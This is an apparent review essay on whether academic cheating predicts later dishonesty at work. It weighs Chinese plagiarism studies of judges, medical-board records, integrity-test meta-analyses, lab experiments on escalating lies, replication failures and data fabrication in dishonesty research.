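Many plagiarism scores clustered just below the limits for awarding a degree. Some students had evidently rewritten just enough to pass, so their lower scores do not necessarily reflect greater honesty. They must have had some idea of their scores before submitting, although CNKI did not sell checks to individuals until June 2022 and a black-market report could cost several thousand yuan.

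The software did not change who entered public service. After its adoption, future officials still copied about 1.1 percentage points more than their classmates. If everyone copies less but the same people still copy most, a stable difference between people is a natural explanation.

Judges who had studied under the new checks were nevertheless slightly fairer than others of the same generation in the same court. Their bias towards larger firms was 0.7 percentage points smaller, their bias towards state-owned companies was 1.0 point smaller, and parties appealed their decisions 0.8 points less often. Liu and colleagues put the improvement at roughly 15 to 17% of the difference between plagiarists and other judges. They conclude that enforcing academic honesty can build lasting habits, but that most of the dishonesty behind the judges' bias is too stable for enforcement to change.

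This is better evidence than any of the surveys offers that preventing cheating improves later conduct. But the 15 to 17% figure doesn't measure the share of dishonesty that comes from habit, because the software prevented only a small part of the copying. Judges above and below the median plagiarism score probably differ by ten percentage points or more in how much they copied, and the software reduced copying by only 0.9 points. Even if copying caused all the extra bias, in proportion to the amount copied, we would expect an improvement of less than 10% of the difference between the two groups. The estimate is larger than that, so it isn't evidence that habit plays only a minor role.

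An improvement that large may mean the software did more than reduce copying. Students who had never planned to plagiarise also learned that their university enforced its rules. Universities that bought the software may have become stricter in other ways at the same time, or the checks may have kept a few of the worst plagiarists from graduating and becoming judges. The improvement could also be due to chance, because although the estimates were all in the same direction, their 95% confidence intervals reached zero or came very close to it.

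### Weak points in the Chinese evidence

Liu and colleagues linked people to dissertations mainly by name and university. They left out the most common 5% of names and anyone with more than one possible match, but they will still have linked some people to a stranger's dissertation. Such mistakes would normally make plagiarists and others look more alike, so they are unlikely to have produced the results. They found dissertations for only 17% of the civil servants and 32% of the judges, partly because many had no postgraduate degree, and the results may not apply to the rest.

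The word "plagiarist" also suggests more copying than the study's definition requires. In the main analysis of court cases, a judge counted as a plagiarist if their score was above the median for judges, so half of all judges with a known score qualified. The average score for public officials was 8.5%, and a minority of very high scores raised that average, so the median was probably lower. Many of the judges labeled plagiarists would have passed their university's check. Liu and colleagues report similar results with other definitions, but the main figures compare judges who copied more with those who copied less, so they can't show whether a few very corrupt judges caused the difference or many judges were slightly biased.

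Software also misses people who pay someone else to write an original dissertation. Times Higher Education's article on the Russian study, *Russian politics ‘plagued by PhD plagiarism’*, points out that governors with clean theses may have hired better ghostwriters. If the same is true of some Chinese officials, the low-scoring group includes people who cheated more thoroughly than the plagiarists. That could distort the results if people who hire ghostwriters tend to avoid public service.

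Liu and colleagues reasoned that detection software would push more dishonest students towards ghostwriters. If those students avoided government jobs, the link between plagiarism and public service should have strengthened after universities adopted the software, but it stayed about the same. The main results were also similar for the years before 2016, when few students knew about the software, so most had little reason to disguise their copying.

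The evidence comes from one country, where judges are civil servants under Communist Party leadership and have wide discretion. In a system with juries, or one that livestreams most trials, the same judges might have less room to favour anyone. The study is a working paper, and some of its figures are inconsistent. The text gives the rise in appeals as 3.3 percentage points but the table gives 2.4, and the introduction describes promotion as 10 to 15% faster although the main estimate is 9%. These discrepancies make the sizes of the effects less certain but don't change their direction.

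### Company leaders and doctors

Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar link in private business. In *Personal Probity and Corporate Malfeasance*, they studied 271 leaders with doctorates at listed Chinese companies. According to Liu and colleagues, the study found a strong correlation between plagiarism in the leaders' dissertations and corporate misconduct.

This extends the evidence beyond government, but a correlation between leaders and companies is harder to interpret than the court results. A company with something to hide may choose a leader who won't ask questions, and a dishonest person may look for a company where misconduct is already normal. In either case, plagiarists would end up leading companies that break more rules even if the leaders had no effect on their conduct. In the court data, changing caseloads helped rule out this kind of matching between judges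 and cases.

Records from medical schools cover a longer period. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) examined 235 graduates of three American schools whom state medical boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003. It compared them with 469 doctors who had graduated from the same schools at around the same time and had no disciplinary record. The staff who collected information from the student files did not know which doctors had later been disciplined.

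The files of 39% of the disciplined doctors described unprofessional behaviour at medical school, compared with 19% of the others. Disciplined doctors were therefore about twice as likely to have such a record, though most had none. After accounting for grades, test scores and other characteristics, the odds ratio was 3.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 4.8. This does not mean "three times as likely", because odds are the number of people with a record divided by the number without one.

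The study is sometimes useful as evidence that conduct persists from training into practice, but it provides little evidence about cheating. Papadakis and colleagues sorted the behaviour into eight types, such as immaturity, poor initiative and difficult relationships with nurses, and none of them was academic dishonesty. The strongest predictor was severe irresponsibility, which included unreliable attendance at clinics and failure to follow up on patient care. It appeared in the files of 20 disciplined doctors and only four doctors who had not been disciplined. Because there were so few cases, the odds ratio of 8.5 is very uncertain (confidence interval 1.8 to 40.1).

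Most of the later offences were not clearly dishonest either. Drug or alcohol use accounted for 15% of the violations, while fraud and improper billing made up only 3%. The link may therefore reflect unreliability or poor self-control more than a willingness to deceive. Teachers had also noticed the behaviour in these files, so a bad report could itself have affected a student's later training or career, unlike plagiarism that nobody detected. A student who secretly copied in every exam, but attended every clinic and took criticism well, would have counted as professional.

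## Personality questionnaires and integrity tests

If a lasting trait makes people dishonest both at university and at work, psychologists should be able to measure it with a questionnaire and use the scores to predict both kinds of dishonesty. Personality researchers and companies that sell honesty tests to employers have tried this.

### Honesty-Humility

Psychologists long described personality with five traits, known as the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. The newer HEXACO model has six, and the main addition is Honesty-Humility. *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating* (2022) reports that Ashton and Lee, who developed the model, define the trait as a tendency to treat others fairly and genuinely, even when one could exploit them without retaliation. It has four parts: sincerity, fairness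 (avoiding fraud and corruption), greed avoidance (little interest in luxury or status) and modesty.

A common version of the questionnaire asks people to rate how far they agree with ten statements for each trait. One of the fairness statements is about being willing to steal a million dollars if there were no chance of getting caught. Anyone who agrees with that has already admitted to a kind of dishonesty, so it would not be surprising if their score predicted lying. The statements about modesty and greed are a better test, because people can be boastful without being dishonest.

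*Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) combined the raw data from 16 studies, with 5,002 responses in total. Participants filled in the questionnaire and had one chance to lie for money, usually about a coin toss or die roll. Their average age was 41, so most were not typical students.

To allow for lucky wins, the researchers adapted the formula for a group's dishonesty rate to individuals, with *d* as the chance that a particular person would lie. They assumed that each standard deviation increase in a trait multiplies the odds of lying, *d*/(1 − *d*), by the same factor, and estimated the factor that best fitted the reports.

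Each extra standard deviation of Honesty-Humility multiplied the odds of lying by 0.53 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.60). An estimated 38% of people one standard deviation below average would lie, compared with 15% of people one standard deviation above. The difference is about 12 percentage points per standard deviation, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.27 between the score and lying. The estimate reaches only 54% at two standard deviations below average, so a very low score is poor evidence that someone lied on a given occasion.

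Modesty and greed avoidance predicted lying roughly as well as sincerity and fairness did, so the result does not depend on a few questions about stealing. It also doesn't seem to come from people trying to match their earlier answers, because the link was no weaker in the half of the studies where at least two weeks passed between the questionnaire and the task.

None of the other five HEXACO traits improved the prediction. People who scored high on Big Five agreeableness lied less, but this difference disappeared once Heck and colleagues accounted for Honesty-Humility. They had also expected that, among people with low Honesty-Humility, conscientious people would lie less than impulsive ones because conscientious people like rules and order, but the data were evidence against this. Thirteen of the 16 studies involved at least one of the four researchers, so more data from other laboratories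 would be useful.

### Traits linked to academic dishonesty

The results for students look different. *Personality, attitude, and demographic correlates of academic dishonesty* (2020), a meta-analysis by Lee, Kuncel and Gau in *Psychological Bulletin*, covers 75 samples with more than 27,000 participants. These were some of its average correlations:

| Characteristic | Correlation with academic dishonesty |
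|---|---|
| Neutralization (excusing bad behaviour as reasonable in the circumstances) | 0.43 |
| Psychopathy | 0.40 |
| Impulsivity | 0.39 |
| Academic self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to study successfully) | −0.28 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.25 |
| Morality | −0.24 |
| Agreeableness | −0.13 |

Psychopathy questionnaires measure traits such as manipulativeness, fearlessness and disregard for rules, which ordinary students have to varying degrees.

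Conscientiousness is clearly linked to academic dishonesty, although it didn't improve predictions of who would lie about coin tosses and dice rolls. A likely reason is that a coin toss needs no preparation. A student who puts off an essay until the night before, or who expects to fail, has a reason to copy that an organised and confident student doesn't have. Academic dishonesty may therefore reflect poor planning and lack of confidence as well as a willingness to deceive.

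The strongest correlate, neutralization, could be a result of cheating as well as a cause. A student who has just copied an assignment has a motive to decide that the deadline was unfair. That would fit the habit explanation, in which excuses come more easily each time, but the correlation alone can't show whether the cheating or the excuses came first.

### What employers' tests ask

*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) describes two types of test. Overt tests include direct questions about attitudes to dishonesty, and sometimes about past offences. Personality-based tests disguise their purpose and are meant to predict a wider range of problems, such as absence, drug use and violence, from traits like reliability and conscientiousness.

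The Stanton Survey, an overt test, has 83 questions about the applicant's history of dishonesty, their attitudes to theft and how common they think theft is. The Personnel Reaction Blank, a personality-based test, asks people whether they would like various jobs and gives them 60 true-or-false statements that do not directly mention misconduct at work.

In *Integrity Tests and Morality*, Connelly, Lilienfeld and Schmeelk (2006) gave 125 psychology students these two tests, another overt test, and measures of psychopathic traits and moral reasoning. Students with worse integrity scores tended to have more psychopathic traits, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. Moral reasoning correlated only weakly (0.2) with the Stanton Survey and not reliably with the other tests, so people who fail an integrity test may be able to reason about moral dilemmas as well as anyone else.

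Poor scores on the Personnel Reaction Blank were linked mainly to blaming other people and to an impulsive disregard for social norms. Poor scores on the overt tests were linked most strongly to a self-centred willingness to manipulate others. Callousness, another psychopathic trait, was not significantly linked to any of the tests. The traits that employers' tests detect therefore seem similar to the excuse-making and impulsivity associated with cheating at university.

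Lucas and Friedrich (2005) looked for this overlap directly by giving integrity tests to college students. They reasoned that being a student is a kind of job and cheating is misconduct on that job, so a test designed for employees should also work for students. Scores correlated moderately to strongly with the cheating students admitted to. The correlations remained after the researchers accounted for similar question formats, students having answered everything at the same time, and the wish to make a good impression.

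This is some of the most direct evidence that one measure can be related to dishonesty in both settings. However, the students reported their own cheating, and adjusting for the wish to make a good impression may not fully correct for differences in how frank they were. If a test asks about past thefts, its score partly reflects admitted misconduct, so a link with cheating could be another correlation between two sets of admissions.

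### Two estimates of how well the tests work

Ones and colleagues collected 665 correlations between integrity tests and conduct or performance at work, covering 576,464 data points. They published the results in 1993 as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. Almost two decades later, Chad Van Iddekinge and three other researchers produced *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, which covered 104 studies and reached much lower figures:

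| What the tests predicted | 1992 estimate | 2012 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct, all measures | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Misconduct that people admitted | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Misconduct from other sources | 0.32 | 0.15 (employee records), 0.11 (reports by others) |
| Job performance | 0.34 | 0.15 |

Misconduct here includes absence and lateness as well as theft. Both sets of estimates are corrected for unreliable measures of conduct. Ones and colleagues also corrected for range restriction. People who get and keep a job differ less in honesty than the applicants did, which makes correlations among employees too low. Applying their average correction to the 2012 figure for misconduct would raise it only from 0.32 to about 0.38.

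The earlier average of 0.47 also combines very different results. Among current employees, overt tests had a corrected correlation of 0.99 with admissions of misconduct made at about the same time, so the test and the admissions were practically the same measure. Employers need to know how well a test predicts applicants' later conduct. When researchers measured that conduct using sources other than the applicants' own admissions, the correlation with misconduct in general was 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based ones.

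For theft alone, the correlation for overt tests was only 0.13. On the bell-curve assumption, an applicant who scored in the less honest half on the test would have a 54% chance of being in the half with more recorded theft. Many thefts go undetected, which lowers the correlation, but Ones and colleagues calculated that correcting for this would raise it only to 0.20, even if theft records had a reliability of just 0.30. They concluded that the tests measure a broad trait, probably conscientiousness, rather than a specific tendency to steal.

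### The dispute over publishers' data

The companies that sell integrity tests benefit from high estimates, and they hold much of the data. Ones and colleagues contacted the publishers and developers of all 43 tests that an earlier review listed as in use in the United States. Only 247 of their 665 correlations came from published studies or reviews. Some publishers sent computer printouts that had never been written up.

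The researchers found almost no difference between published and unpublished results. That does not rule out bias, because a company's own study can also appear in a journal. Van Iddekinge's team instead compared studies by who had written them. The average correlation with job performance was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by other people. This comparison did not cover misconduct, so it is only indirect evidence of how much publishers' studies exaggerate the link with dishonesty.

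Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, replied that the new meta-analysis used only part of the evidence and included scales that were not integrity tests. They also argued that the gap between publishers' results and other researchers' results need not reflect bias, since publishers might, for example, have access to employers who keep better records. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, also objected to the suggestion of bias and complained that the meta-analysis left out whole types of study, including laboratory experiments and studies that tracked misconduct over time.

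Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) defended those exclusions in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*. Only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the older meta-analysis met their standards. Some of the types of study they had excluded gave suspiciously high corrected correlations, up to 0.80 when the test was compared with a polygraph (lie detector).

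Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to explain the disagreement. They thought the exclusions, the statistical corrections and chance were all unlikely explanations. They could not find the cause because neither team had fully documented the individual results it used.

Later work suggests that the older corrections may have been too large. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that researchers often took range corrections meant for studies of applicants and applied them to studies of existing employees, which needed little correction. Their revised estimate of the correlation between integrity tests and job performance is 0.31, down from 0.41 in an influential 1998 summary. They also found that the correlation varies widely and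 is below 0.05 in roughly one setting in ten. For misconduct, 0.32 is a safer working figure than 0.47, though much of even that correlation comes from people's own reports of their misconduct.

### When the situation leaves little room for a trait

A trait can also matter in one situation and hardly at all in another. Markowitz and Levine (2021), in *It’s the Situation and Your Disposition*, tested this with 114 students at the University of Oregon. The students had four minutes to search 20 grids for pairs of numbers that added up to exactly 10, and the researchers told them they could earn 25 cents for each grid they solved. One group shredded their worksheets and reported their own scores, so they could lie without being caught. The other group handed in their worksheets.

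Honesty-Humility had a correlation of −0.40 with the number of grids solved among students who handed in their work, but only −0.10 with the number claimed among those who used the shredder. This is strange evidence about cheating, even though the trait seems to have mattered in only one situation. The stronger correlation is with correct answers that the researchers checked, so students could not have raised those scores by lying.

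The difference between the groups could also easily be due to chance. If the trait mattered equally in both, groups of this size would still show a gap at least as large about 9% of the time. The gap was smaller and not significant when Markowitz and Levine compared claimed scores in both groups. They also found no significant difference of this kind in data from 5,757 participants at many laboratories.

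Bond and colleagues (2013) gave some participants a strong incentive to lie and others a strong incentive to tell the truth. Everyone in the first group lied and everyone in the second was honest, so no personality questionnaire could have predicted who would lie within either group, even if the participants differed greatly in Honesty-Humility. Circumstances also affected the Chinese judges who had plagiarised. They favoured powerful litigants much less when the court livestreamed the trial.

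Small changes to a task seem to matter much less. Heck and colleagues found that Honesty-Humility predicted lying about equally well whether the chance of an honest win was higher or lower, even though a claimed win looks more suspicious when an honest win is unlikely. That chance varied fairly little across their 16 studies, so a larger change might still matter.

### How much a shared trait could explain

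We can estimate how strongly a trait would, by itself, link academic dishonesty to workplace misconduct. Suppose the trait correlates at *a* with academic dishonesty and at *b* with workplace misconduct, and nothing else connects the two. On average, a student one standard deviation above the mean in academic dishonesty will be *a* standard deviations above the mean on the trait, and therefore *ab* standard deviations above the mean in workplace misconduct. The correlation between the two behaviors is then *ab*.

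Integrity tests and psychopathy questionnaires measure overlapping traits, so we can treat them as rough measures of the same thing. Psychopathy has a correlation of 0.40 with academic dishonesty, and integrity tests have one of 0.32 with misconduct at work. Multiplying the two gives an estimated correlation of 0.13 between academic dishonesty and misconduct at work, or 0.19 if we use the older estimate of 0.47 for integrity tests. Questionnaires measure traits imperfectly, so we should divide these products by the questionnaires' reliability. Using 0.74, the figure for Honesty-Humility in the 16 studies, raises them to 0.17 and 0.25. This correction may be too large, since the published correlations may already allow for some of the error.

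Nonis and Swift found a correlation of 0.66 between admitted dishonesty at college and at work. For a shared trait to produce that correlation by itself, it would need a correlation of 0.81 with each, and none of these questionnaires comes close. But the figure of 0.66 is probably inflated, because people who are frank about cheating at college are likely to be frank about dishonesty at work too. The rough estimate for actual conduct was between 0.17 and 0.24, and a shared trait could account for most or all of a link that size.

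The trait could also account for much less of the link. If we measure misconduct by employee records, its correlation with integrity tests is 0.15, and the trait would produce a link of only 0.06, or 0.08 after correcting for reliability. Records miss a lot of misconduct, so these estimates are probably too low. If they were right, incentives, habit or something else would account for more than half of the link.

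Questionnaires may also miss much of what makes people consistent. If Honesty-Humility correlates at 0.27 with lying in each of two paid tasks, it alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.07 between the tasks, or 0.10 with perfect measurement. But Thielmann and colleagues found that people were strongly consistent across such tasks. Either people have a lasting readiness to lie that the questionnaire only partly measures, or their circumstances stayed similar over the three years.

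More than one trait is probably involved. Greed and a willingness to exploit others predict lying for money, while impulsivity and poor organisation are linked to academic dishonesty and probably to absence and lateness at work. A student who copied an essay because they had forgotten the deadline may later be unreliable at work but not steal. Surveys that add all kinds of misconduct into one total cannot distinguish that student from one who copied because it was easy to get away with.

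## Experiments on whether one dishonest act leads to more

Cheating can predict later dishonesty without causing any of it. Suppose that 30% of people cheat 80% of the time, that everyone else cheats 10% of the time, and that no act affects the next. Of those who cheat on the first occasion, 64% will cheat on the second, compared with 16% of those who don't. The first act is evidence of which group someone belongs to, but preventing it would not make that person any less likely to cheat later.

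To find out whether cheating makes people more dishonest, researchers have to change how much some people cheat, by a means unrelated to their character, and then tempt everyone equally. In the example, suppose a coin toss determines who gets the first opportunity. On the second occasion, 31% of both groups would cheat, unless cheating leads to more cheating, in which case the rate would be higher among those who had both opportunities. In a natural experiment, outside events determine who has more opportunity to cheat, as when Chinese universities adopted plagiarism checks at different times.

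People may cheat more as a session goes on simply because they have noticed that nobody is checking, so an increase in cheating isn't enough to show that one dishonest act leads to more. Reeck and Ariely (2025) describe another possible reason in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*. In earlier research, people cheated more when they believed it was their last chance, apparently because they would regret missing it.

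### Temptation that rises in steps

*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) tested a common account of corporate scandals, that they grow gradually from small infractions. In the first study, people could cheat for money in several rounds. The reward for cheating rose gradually for some and suddenly for others, but both groups had the same reward in the last round. People cheated more in that round if the reward had risen gradually.

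In another of their studies, 92 people did 50 rounds of a task with dots. In each round, dots appeared briefly on either side of a line, and the participant reported which side had more. One side always paid better, so when the other side had more dots, a wrong answer earned more than a right one. One group faced this conflict more and more often as the task went on, while the other faced it only in the last five rounds. Reeck and Ariely reanalysed the data and found that 26.1% of the gradual group (12 people) chose the better-paid side every time in those five rounds, compared with 6.5% of the sudden group (3 people). A further study with 207 people showed the same pattern.

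Just before the last five rounds, participants rated excuses such as "Selecting the side with fewer dots is okay as long as you tried." People in the gradual group accepted these excuses more readily, and this statistically accounted for part of their extra cheating. Welsh and colleagues saw this as moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for persuading oneself that the usual standards don't apply. But everyone who cheated throughout the last five rounds had begun their unbroken run of better-paid answers before they rated the excuses. Although some of the early answers in a run may have been honest, the gradual group had already had chances to cheat, so they could have come to accept the excuses after they started cheating.

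The experiment shows that gradual temptation leads to more cheating than sudden temptation. It is weaker evidence that the small acts caused the larger ones, because a sudden jump in temptation may make people stop and think. Belot and van de Ven (2019), in *Is Dishonesty Persistent?*, point out that in the first study, people whose reward jumped from low to high cheated no less at the end than people whose reward had been high all along. The group with constantly high rewards had been strongly tempted in every round, so if each act made the next easier, they should have ended up cheating more.

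Welsh and colleagues also reduced the effect by asking some participants to write down an outcome they wanted to avoid and how they would avoid it. These participants cheated less at the end. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that the researchers advise managers to deal with minor misconduct before it escalates. That may be sensible, but none of the comparisons described here tested what happens when someone catches a small offence.

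### Lies about jars of pennies

Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016) measured how the size of a lie changes with repetition. They showed 55 people pictures of glass jars of pennies and asked them to advise a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, on how much money each jar held. In some blocks of 60 trials, participants earned more if the partner overestimated the amount. The researchers calculated the size of each lie by comparing the advice with what the same person said about the same jar when accuracy paid best.

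The lies grew when they benefited the participant, whether they hurt or helped the partner. They didn't grow when exaggerating cost the participant money. In a follow-up with 25 people, lies that benefited only the participant grew, but lies that benefited only the partner did not. Tiredness or a general drift in people's estimates therefore probably doesn't explain the growth.

When the lies came at the partner's expense, their average size correlated with the trial number at 0.66. This measures how steadily the average across 55 people rose, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. If individual trends follow a bell curve, the published test result implies that roughly a third of participants didn't tell bigger lies as the trials went on.

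Twenty-five of the participants did the task in a brain scanner. The researchers looked mainly at the amygdala, a region that responds to emotional situations. It responded less to self-serving lies later in the block than to lies of the same size earlier. A larger drop in the response from one lie to the next also predicted a larger increase in the lie after that. This fits the idea that lying feels less uncomfortable with practice. But the study had no comparison group that was kept from lying in the early trials. Participants may have become more confident that their partner would never find out, which could explain both the weaker response and the bigger lies.

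### From occasional to continuous cheating

Reeck and Ariely asked whether people eventually stop giving honest answers. In the first of their six experiments, 36 students did 100 trials of the dots task without pay and then 100 with pay. In the paid trials, choosing one side paid 5 cents and choosing the other paid half a cent. When the lower-paying side had more dots, students gave the wrong answer 9% of the time without pay and 51% of the time with pay.

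The researchers counted students as continuous cheaters if they chose the better-paid side on every one of the last 10% of trials on which they could gain by lying. Nineteen of the 36 students became continuous cheaters, starting anywhere from the 3rd trial to the 89th. They also began to answer faster. Reeck and Ariely take this as a sign that the students had stopped thinking about each decision, but pressing the same button every time is quicker anyway.

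The table shows the results of all six experiments. The last three reanalyse data from earlier studies, including those of Garrett and Welsh.

| Experiment | People | Condition | Continuous cheaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | Paid dots task | 53% |
| 2 | 78 | Paid dots task | 19% |
| 3 | 79 | Saw their earnings so far | 45% |
| | | Saw how often they had chosen each side | 10% |
| 4a | 89 | Lost money before each round (fourth round) | 66% |
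| | | Won money before each round (fourth round) | 26% |
| 4b | 25 | Lies helped both people | 72% |
| | | Lies helped the liar and hurt the partner | 52% |
| | | Lies helped the partner and cost the liar | 8% |
| 4c | 92 | Temptation grew gradually | 26% |
| | | Temptation came suddenly | 7% |

Feedback made the largest practical difference. People who could see that they had chosen the left side far more often than the right were much less likely to cheat continuously than people who saw only their earnings. Among the participants who lost money on a rigged slot machine, the rate of continuous cheating rose from 38% in the first round to 66% in the fourth. Their losses were also growing, so their earlier cheating may not have caused the rise.

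The percentages of continuous cheaters also include people who were willing to cheat from the start and never became more dishonest. In the first experiment, the last 10% of tempting trials amounts to about five trials. Someone with a constant 80% chance of lying on each tempting trial would lie on all five about a third of the time and seem to have become a continuous cheater. In the second and third experiments, at least one person began cheating continuously on the first trial.

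Behaviour before the switch gives mixed evidence. In the first experiment, the students who later cheated continuously had lied on 29% of their earlier opportunities, about the same as the 23% for everyone else, which fits a change brought on by the task. In the second experiment, the figures were 47% and 18%, so the eventual continuous cheaters were already less honest, as we would expect if they differed in a lasting trait.

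The cheating also depended heavily on the payments. In Garrett's data, the same people cheated continuously in one block and stopped in another where lying no longer paid. In the second experiment, participants could choose equal pay for both sides in a final round, which would earn even an honest person less ($2.50 instead of $3.20). About two-thirds of the fairly honest participants chose it, as did 5 of the 15 continuous cheaters. Those who switched to equal pay no longer favoured either side, but this is not strong evidence of reform because a wrong answer no longer earned them anything.

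### When the reward for lying falls

Belot and van de Ven tested more directly whether dishonesty persists. If lying becomes a habit, people who have lied for large rewards should still lie more than others when the rewards shrink.

In one study, students played sellers and buyers. Each seller drew a green card, for a good product, or a red card, for a bad one, and could lie about the colour. With high incentives, the seller earned €30 if the buyer guessed green and nothing otherwise. With low incentives, the seller earned €18 if the buyer guessed green and €12 otherwise. In the first experiment, with 138 people, sellers with a red card lied 87% of the time under high incentives and 27% after the incentives fell. Sellers who started with low incentives lied 48% of the time.

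The second experiment, with 188 people, added a group that had low incentives throughout. This group lied 49% of the time in the second half, compared with 37% for sellers who had first had high incentives. If lying were habit-forming, the sellers who started with high incentives would have lied more. But the groups had only about 30 sellers each, and the published significance level implies a 95% interval for the effect of starting with high incentives from about 30 points less lying to 6 points more. The earlier lies could therefore still have caused a small lasting increase in lying.

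The sessions lasted at most about 90 minutes, and Belot and van de Ven acknowledge that a habit may take longer to form. They also cite a review of 90 studies of private die rolls, coin tosses and similar tasks, which found no clear trend towards more or less lying when people repeated the tasks. That makes the growing lies in the penny-jar experiment look less typical of paid cheating tasks.

### Making up for a bad act

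People might also respond to their own dishonesty by behaving better, which some economists call conscience accounting. It is the reverse of what psychologists call moral licensing, the idea that a good deed makes people feel entitled to a bad one. If people balance their acts this way, someone who has just cheated should be more honest for a while.

The sellers in Belot and van de Ven's first experiment seemed to do this, because they lied less under low incentives if they had started with high ones. But lying also declined over time in the group whose incentives never changed. After the researchers allowed for that decline, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

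*Essays in Moral Decisions* (Martuza, 2024) reports evidence against compensation from a much larger study of 5,091 people, which repeated and extended work by Conway and Peetz. Conway and Peetz had proposed that people compensate for a recent act they remember but act consistently with a distant one. In the new study, people who recalled a moral act expressed stronger intentions to help others than people who recalled an immoral or neutral one, however long ago it happened, whereas compensation predicts the opposite.

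The study measured intentions to help rather than honesty. It also doesn't show that bad acts lead to more bad acts. To show that, people who recalled an immoral act would have to report weaker intentions to help than people who recalled a neutral one.

Feess and co-authors tested licensing by measuring actual false claims. Participants could inflate an insurance claim after either choosing to invest in preventing losses or having a computer make the choice. The effect was in the direction licensing predicts but not statistically significant. Overall, there is little evidence that people reliably make up for one dishonest act with an honest one.

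### Spread to another kind of dishonesty

In all the escalation experiments, people repeated nearly the same act within a short time, so even a firm finding that lying about dots leads to more lying about dots would not show that copying in exams leads to fraud. Reeck and Ariely note this limit and suggest that people may see dishonest acts in different tasks as isolated events, which would make escalation less likely.

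Their third experiment offers limited evidence on whether cheating spreads to other kinds of dishonesty. After the dot task, participants answered questions about taking copier paper from work. Continuous cheaters expected to feel less ashamed of it than the others did, but they may have been less prone to shame before the experiment. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback is more useful, because the researchers controlled who saw which. One kind greatly reduced continuous cheating, yet the two groups judged taking the paper about equally wrong. If cheating on the dots had loosened people's general standards, the group that cheated more should have judged the theft more leniently. With only 79 people and a question about a hypothetical theft, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

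None of these experiments led some people to cheat in one setting and then measured what they did in another. A proper test might randomly assign students to a supervised or unsupervised quiz, then check their travel expense claims a month later. The spread of plagiarism software in China came closer, but its estimated effects on judges' rulings were barely distinguishable from chance.

### Results that did not hold up

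Many published findings about dishonesty may be unreliable. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) examined 286 statistical tests from 99 articles published before 2019, and about two-thirds of the tests were statistically significant. To see whether that share was plausible, Bartoš used a method based on how far the significant results lie beyond the usual threshold. When studies are strong and the effects are real, many results fall well past the threshold instead of only just passing it, as they do in weak studies.

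Most of the significant results were close to the threshold. An estimated 8% of all the tests researchers had run, including unpublished ones, were significant, which suggests that many failures were never published. If other researchers repeated the significant studies exactly, about 38% would be significant again (95% interval 26 to 49%). Of the 61 articles with more than one test, 11 had results too uniform to be likely without some selection.

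Results are more convincing when they come from large samples and have very small p-values. The effect of feedback on continuous cheating (p = 0.001) is therefore more convincing than the finding that continuous cheating increased faster among people who lost money (p = 0.05), although both experiments had fewer than 100 participants.

One of the best-known results in the field failed to replicate. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Their participants did the number-grid task that Markowitz and Levine also used. Among those who reported their own scores, people who had tried to recall the Commandments claimed to have solved 2.77 grids on average, compared with 4.22 for people who had recalled books they read at school.

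Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,786 people across 25 laboratories (*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, 2018). In the main analysis, people who recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more grids on average than the comparison group. The 95% interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which rules out a reduction anywhere near the original 1.45. The original researchers suggested that smaller testing groups or participants' greater awareness of dishonesty research might explain the difference, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*.

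The failure concerns moral reminders, so it doesn't discredit the grid task. Fare dodgers in Lyon cheated less just after paying a fine, and the failure weakens the explanation that the fine had reminded them of the rules.

### Fabricated data

In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people are more honest when they sign a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they sign it at the bottom. Their evidence included a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurance company. In 2020, the five researchers and two others published six studies that failed to reproduce the laboratory results, according to Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists who check published data. The following year, the blog presented evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

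In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, the same bloggers (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) reported separate tampering in the paper's first laboratory experiment. There, signing at the top had apparently cut the share of people who overstated their puzzle scores from 79% to 37%. Eight rows of the spreadsheet were duplicated or out of order, and they showed a very large effect in the predicted direction. A hidden file in which Excel stores the order of its calculations indicated that someone had moved rows by hand from one experimental group to another. Ariely had supervised the insurance study, and Gino had collected and analysed the data for the laboratory experiment. The bloggers wrote that they did not know for sure who had fabricated the insurance data.

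That post began a series about four papers co-authored by Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School. Journals have retracted all four. *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (Carapezza, 2025) reports that an internal investigation found falsified data behind Gino's research on why people lie and cheat. In November 2026, *Data Falsificada #5* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2026) presented evidence of fraud in a fifth paper, which was about leadership.

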